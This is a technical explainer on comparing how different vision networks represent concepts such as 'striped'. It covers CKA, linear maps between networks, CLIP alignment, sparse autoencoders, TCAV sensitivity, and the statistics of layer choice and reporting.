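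CKA can also be low for two networks that compute the same function. If a layer has two channels, each with a variance of 1, multiplying the second by 10 needn't change the network's function. But the variances change from (1, 1) to (1, 100), and CKA between the original and rescaled layers is only 0.71. The network that no longer represents stripes therefore scores higher than the rescaled network, which computes the same function as the original. CKA is more useful for finding layers worth comparing than for comparing explanations.

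### A linear map between two networks

A linear map translates one network's activations into the other's coordinates. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, fitted such maps between ten convolutional ImageNet classifiers. For each pair, they took the activations $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ just before the final classifier, and used all 1.3 million training images to find the matrix $M$ that makes

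$$M f_A(x) \approx f_B(x)$$

as accurate as possible, with a penalty on large weights. They then fed the translated activations to network B's classifier.

| Activations from A | Classifier from B | A's own accuracy | Accuracy after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 | Inception-v2 | 71.1% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-v1-152 | ResNet-v2-152 | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| PNASNet-Large | ResNet-v2-152 | 82.9% | 82.5% |
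| PNASNet-Large, untrained | PNASNet-Large | 0.07% | 5.5% |

Across all pairs of trained networks, A lost a median of 1.9% of its accuracy through translation, and at most 11.6%. ResNet-v2's classifier was more accurate with PNASNet's activations than with ResNet-v2's own, which give 78.7% accuracy.

High accuracy after translation does not by itself show that two networks have similar activations. McNeely-White and colleagues prove that a map without any loss exists for every pair of these classifiers. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the matrices of the two final classifiers and $C_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $C_B$, the map is

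$$M = C_B^{+} C_A .$$

The lossless map from network A to network B computes A's class scores and then finds an activation that B's classifier turns into the same scores. This would work even if B's own activations were random. McNeely-White and colleagues therefore fitted their maps without using the classifiers or the class labels. They also mapped trained networks to an untrained PNASNet. The lossless map would have preserved the trained networks' full accuracy, but the fitted maps reached at most 0.08%, so the regression had not found the lossless map.

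These results are good evidence that convolutional networks with different architectures share most of the information they need for the 1,000 classes. A map between networks could still lose a concept that matters little for those classes. In the example with variances of 10 and 1, a map from the network without stripes to the one with them explains 10/11 of the variance, an $R^2$ of 0.91, but captures none of the variance due to stripes. A more direct test is to translate the activations of striped and plain images and check whether A's "striped" classifier still separates them.

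McNeely-White and colleagues repeated the experiment with four convolutional face-recognition networks, which differed in architecture, training data or both. Translating between networks with a map reduced the accuracy in deciding whether two photographs show the same person by at most 1.0%. Without a map, accuracy was close to chance. However, they fitted each map to pairs of different photographs of the same person. This favours properties that stay constant between photographs, so the map could lose "smiling" without affecting the result.

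### Using CLIP as a common reference

CLIP is a model trained on captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) map other networks' activations to CLIP's image vectors, so that an analyst can describe a concept in words instead of collecting pictures of it. The map turns an activation $a$ into $W^{\top}a + b$, which the analyst compares with the vector $t$ that CLIP gives to a phrase such as "a photo of something with striped texture".

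One test used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 28 labelled attributes. The average AUC was 0.8, with the best results for object parts and the worst for colours. Across the wider set of ResNets and vision transformers, the maps often had an $R^2$ above 0.6. The maps fitted less well when they went from a space with few dimensions to one with many, so a poor fit may be due to the number of channels.

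The method also gives a concept vector in the network's own activation space. Leaving out the normalisation in the cosine, the match with the phrase is

$$t \cdot (W^{\top}a + b) = (Wt) \cdot a + t \cdot b ,$$

so $Wt$ plays the role of a CAV. An analyst could calculate it for two convolutional networks from the same phrase and compare the sensitivities of the zebra score. Like the normal of a linear classifier, though, $Wt$ is a vector for detecting the concept and may not point in the direction in which stripes change the activation.

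The images used to fit the map also matter. If most striped things in them are zebras, a network that recognises zebras by their shape can still predict CLIP's values for "striped". Photographs of striped fabrics would reveal this. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still relies on maps to CLIP and notes that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of its space. Comparing how two networks rank the images is therefore safer than comparing their cosines directly.

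### Channels that respond to the same places

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, look for single channels that behave alike in different models. Their eight models include three convolutional ResNet-50s, which learned from class labels, from captions and without labels. The others are two vision transformers and three image generators. The method has three steps:

1. Feed 1,600 images made by a generator to the other models, enlarge the activation maps to the same size, and correlate every channel of the generator with every channel of each model, over all images and positions.
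2. Keep a pair only if each channel is among the five most correlated with the other.
3. Keep the generator's channels that have a partner in all the models, and group those that respond alike.

About 50 concepts typically remained, including contours, colours and parts of objects. Because the correlation covers positions, a match means that the channels respond to the same places in the images. A match is therefore stronger evidence than a similar ranking of whole images, which Mikriukov and colleagues measured for detectors.

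But 50 concepts are few compared with the roughly 22,700 channels that ResNet-50 has after its ReLUs, so the figure doesn't measure how similar two networks are overall. The method also misses any concept that two ResNets share but the generator lacks. The second step sets no minimum correlation, so the most correlated pair of channels always passes, even if the two networks have nothing in common. The analyst should therefore report the correlations and repeat the matching with an untrained network. A follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), matches units between different models of similar size and repeats this with increasingly large models, but its vision examples are all transformers.

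### Predicting one network's concepts from another

A concept may be a single channel in one network and a mixture of many in another. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, allow for this with a method called RSVC. They extract ten concepts per class from network A with CRAFT, which gives the strength $u$ of each concept in every image patch. They then try to predict these strengths from all of network B's activations $A_B$, by choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

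$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert A_B w - u \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The second term pushes most weights to zero. The similarity is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths on new images. Predicting A from B can give a different similarity than predicting B from A, because B may contain all of A's concepts as well as others.

To test the method on a known difference, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help distinguish them. The second network's activations predicted two of the first network's other eider concepts well, but failed to predict its pink-square concept, with a correlation near zero. The penalty may exaggerate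 such differences because it also removes faint signals, and a correlation of zero doesn't prove that the second network's activations contain no trace of the square.

Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6 between an ImageNet ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. For rugby balls, ResNet-50 had a concept that combined the ball with players' arms. Predictions of this concept from ResNet-18 were too low for pictures of limbs and balls together, and too high for close-ups of balls and for players' legs. Unlike CKA, such pictures show an analyst what is missing.

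Kondapaneni and colleagues also varied how they trained the bird classifiers. Two ResNet-18s with different seeds had very similar concepts. Leaving 169 classes of waterbirds out of the training data made few more concepts dissimilar, although accuracy on all birds fell from 34% to 25%, even after they retrained the final classifier. Adding photographs of cars changed the concepts more, and starting from a network trained on ImageNet changed them most. However, they compared only one pair of seeds, so we don't know how much similarity varies by chance.

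The replacement test relates a concept's similarity across the two networks to A's predictions. It replaces the concept's strengths in A with those predicted from B, rebuilds A's activations, and runs the rest of A. The less similar an important concept was, the more A's predictions changed. The test shows whether B contains the information A uses, but not whether B uses the concept too, because it doesn't involve B's classifier.

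### One dictionary for several networks

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid matching concepts afterwards by training a single list of concepts for several networks. Each network $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi_i$ and its own dictionary $D_i$, but entry 17 of the code has to stand for the same concept in all of them. In each training step, they choose one network at random, encode its activations $A_i$, and use the code to reconstruct the activations of every network:

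$$z = \Psi_i(A_i), \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_j \lVert A_j - zD_j \rVert .$$

The experiment used the last layers of DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT, with 6,144 concepts. All three models are vision transformers, so the result is not direct evidence about convolutional networks. On images outside the training set, a code from one model explained part of the variation in the others' activations. This is evidence of shared information, because an arbitrary pairing of concepts wouldn't help predict activations on new images.

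The first measure of sharing compares how often a concept is active in each model. More than 1,000 concepts were about equally active in all three models. But a concept that is active on 1,000 image patches in each model gets a perfect score even if the three sets of patches don't overlap. A second measure counts only patches on which the concept is active in all three models. For the roughly 100 most important concepts, this happened in 50% to 80% of cases.

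Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that important concepts are widely shared, because a concept's importance correlated with its number of joint activations at 0.63. Part of this correlation comes from how they measure importance, which is by a concept's mean contribution to the reconstruction. A concept that is rarely active has both a low mean and few joint activations. This kind of importance also differs from influence on a class score.

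When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each model, only 23% to 38% of the shared dictionary's concepts had a match in the separate autoencoders with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. Joint training may also combine features that a single model keeps apart. To test this for convolutional networks, one could train a shared dictionary on several ResNets and use labelled images to check, in each network separately, whether the "striped" entry detects stripes.

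### The same representation with opposite weights

Even a perfect score on all these measures doesn't mean that two networks have the same reasons for a decision. Suppose networks A and B have exactly the same layer with three channels, for stripes, the shape of a horse, and black-and-white colouring. They differ only in how they compute the zebra score. A uses the weights (1, 1, 0) and B uses (−1, 1, 2):

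| Image | Channels | Zebra score in A | Zebra score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Brown horse | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian crossing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Tiger | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |

If everything striped in the training data is black and white, and vice versa, the two networks give identical scores for every training image. Their activations are identical for all images, so CKA is 1, a linear map converts one set of activations into the other without error, every channel in one network has an exact match in the other, and one dictionary fits both. Yet stripes raise the zebra score in A and lower it in B, so the TCAV score along the vector (1, 0, 0) is 1 in A and 0 in B.

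TCAV shows the difference between the two networks only with suitable probe images. If the striped images are all black and white too, the difference of means is (1, 0, 1). The sensitivity along this vector is 1 in both networks, so the explanations seem to agree. The analyst needs images of coloured stripes to tell the networks apart.

Another option is to fit a linear map $M$ from A to B, translate A's concept vector $v$ into $Mv$, and measure B's sensitivity along $Mv$. This works if $M$ is the identity, but can fail if $M$ is fitted on images where stripes and black-and-white colouring always occur together. The regression then can't determine which of A's two channels corresponds to B's stripe channel. A small penalty on the weights makes it use half of each, which turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0, 0.5). B's sensitivity along this vector is $-0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which has the wrong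 sign even though the map's $R^2$ on those images is 1.

### Comparing effects instead of vectors

For a comparison of how two networks use a concept, the analyst doesn't have to translate any vectors. Let $d$ be the difference of means for a concept, without shortening it to length 1, and $g$ the gradient of the class score. If B's activations are an invertible linear transformation of A's, $a_B = Ma_A$, and the scores are the same, then $d_B = Md_A$ and $g_B = M^{-\top}g_A$, so

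$$g_B \cdot d_B = g_A^{\top}M^{-1}Md_A = g_A \cdot d_A .$$

The product does not depend on the coordinates. It estimates how much the class score would change if an image went from lacking the concept to showing it, assuming the score changes at a constant rate.

Class scores can have different scales in different networks, so the analyst should divide the product by the standard deviation of the class score over a common set of images. Unlike the TCAV score, the result also shows the size of the effect.

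### A difference of 0.25

Suppose the TCAV score of "striped" for zebras is 0.80 in network A and 0.55 in network B, both with the same probe images. Whether the difference of 0.25 means anything depends on the claim and on how much the scores vary. Write $\sigma_R$ for the standard deviation over random image sets, $\sigma_L$ for that over layers the analyst could equally well have chosen, and $\sigma_S$ for that over training seeds. With $r$ random sets and one layer per network, the standard error of the difference between two trained models is

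$$\sqrt{2\left(\sigma_L^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{r}\right)} .$$

A claim about two architectures has to allow for the seeds as well. With $m$ trained networks of each architecture and the same layer in each of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_S^2}{m} + \sigma_L^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{mr}\right)} .$$

All the spreads in the next table are invented, and $r$ is 30. In case 2, the scores 0.80 and 0.55 are also averages over five networks of each architecture.

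| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over random sets | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Spread over layers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Spread over seeds | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Networks per architecture | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Standard error, two trained models | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.284 |
| Standard error, two architectures | 0.225 | 0.078 | 0.293 |
| What the difference supports | A claim about the two models | A claim about the architectures | Neither |

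As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least twice its standard error. In case 1, the difference of 0.25 is 3.3 times the standard error for the two trained models, but only 1.1 times the standard error for the two architectures. A developer who has to choose between these two models can use the result, but retraining either of them might reverse it. Training five networks of each architecture would reduce the standard error for the architectures to 0.119. The difference would then be just over twice the standard error if the averages stayed at 0.80 and 0.55, which they may not.

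Case 2 supports a claim about the architectures only if the networks also had the same training data and settings. Otherwise the difference can only be attributed to the training procedure as a whole. In case 3, the choice of layer alone could produce the gap. The analyst could still say that these two layers differ, because the random sets contribute a standard error of only 0.026. With one random set instead of 30, the standard error would be 0.14, and even this claim would be doubtful.

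To show that networks A and B differ on "striped", the analyst has to test the difference between their scores. A significant result in network A and a non-significant one in network B isn't enough, because the two scores could be nearly equal and fall on either side of the threshold.

### Which layers should be compared?

The simplest rule is to compare layers at equal relative depth. Its advantage is that the analyst can fix it before seeing any results. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that it suits networks of the same family, since the similarity between layers of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 followed their relative depth. The rule failed for a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, because the first 26 layers tested in the ResNet were most similar to the first four of the transformer's twelve blocks. For the convolutional detectors that Mikriukov and colleagues studied, relative depth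 gave only a range of layers, not an exact layer.

Another option is to compare the networks at their best layers, which is fairer when concepts become readable at different depths. Each network's best layer should be the one with the highest separability on a separate set of images. It must not be chosen for the highest TCAV score or the largest difference, because that choice would create part of the result.

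To estimate the size of this bias, suppose two identical networks have ten layers each, and every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between two scores from the same depth then has a standard deviation of 0.14. The largest of ten such differences is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.22. Picking the depth at which A exceeds B most would therefore produce, on average, nearly the whole gap of 0.25 even if the networks were identical. Neighbouring layers have related errors, so the real bias would usually be smaller.

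The bias remains if the analyst picks the layer with the highest score in A and then uses the layer at the same relative depth in B. The highest of ten scores is on average 0.15 too high, while selection doesn't inflate B's score. Taking the highest score in both networks doesn't fully cancel the bias if one has 20 layers and the other has 10. The larger network has more scores to choose from, so its highest score is on average 0.19 too high, compared with 0.15 for the smaller one.

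Reporting the scores for all layers avoids having to choose between layers and shows whether a difference is confined to one depth. The analyst still needs a rule for summarising the scores, such as averaging over the second half of each network, and should leave out final layers in which every CAV has a score of 0 or 1. An average can also hide a real change of sign between layers. A sensible compromise is to fix one rule in advance for the main comparison and publish the other layers' scores next to it. CKA can help to set that rule if the analyst calculates CKA on other images and before looking at the TCAV scores.

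### What a comparison should report

Each of these problems can be checked only if the analyst publishes the relevant information. The entries below are invented and continue case 2:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Stripes raise the zebra score more in architecture A than in B |
| The networks | Five seeds per architecture, with the same training data and settings |
| The probe images | The same 200 striped images for both, half of them coloured, and the same negatives |
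| Separability on new images | 93% in A, 91% in B |
| The layer rule | Highest separability on separate images, without the last block; other layers in an appendix |
| TCAV scores | 0.80 in A and 0.55 in B, with null scores of 0.50 and 30 random sets of equal size |
| Spreads | 0.10 over random sets, 0.05 over layers, 0.05 over seeds |
| Size of the effect | 0.6 standard deviations of the zebra score in A, 0.1 in B |
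| Effect of editing the image | Stripes added to photographs of horses raise the score by 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B, in the same units |
| Similarity of the concept | B's activations predict A's "striped" with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.90 between seeds of A and 0.40 for A's "dotted" |

Interpreting the last row requires both comparison values. A correlation of 0.85 would mean little if B's activations predicted unrelated concepts equally well, and it would point to a real difference between A and B if two training runs of A with different seeds reached 0.99. For example, Kondapaneni and colleagues found an average concept similarity of 0.80 between vision transformers with two different kinds of pretraining, and 0.89 between two that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed used for further training.

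Many developers can't train each version five times. If the developer of the skin-cancer classifier has one old and one new network, they should name those two networks in the first row and make no claim about the general effect of the new images or the new architecture.
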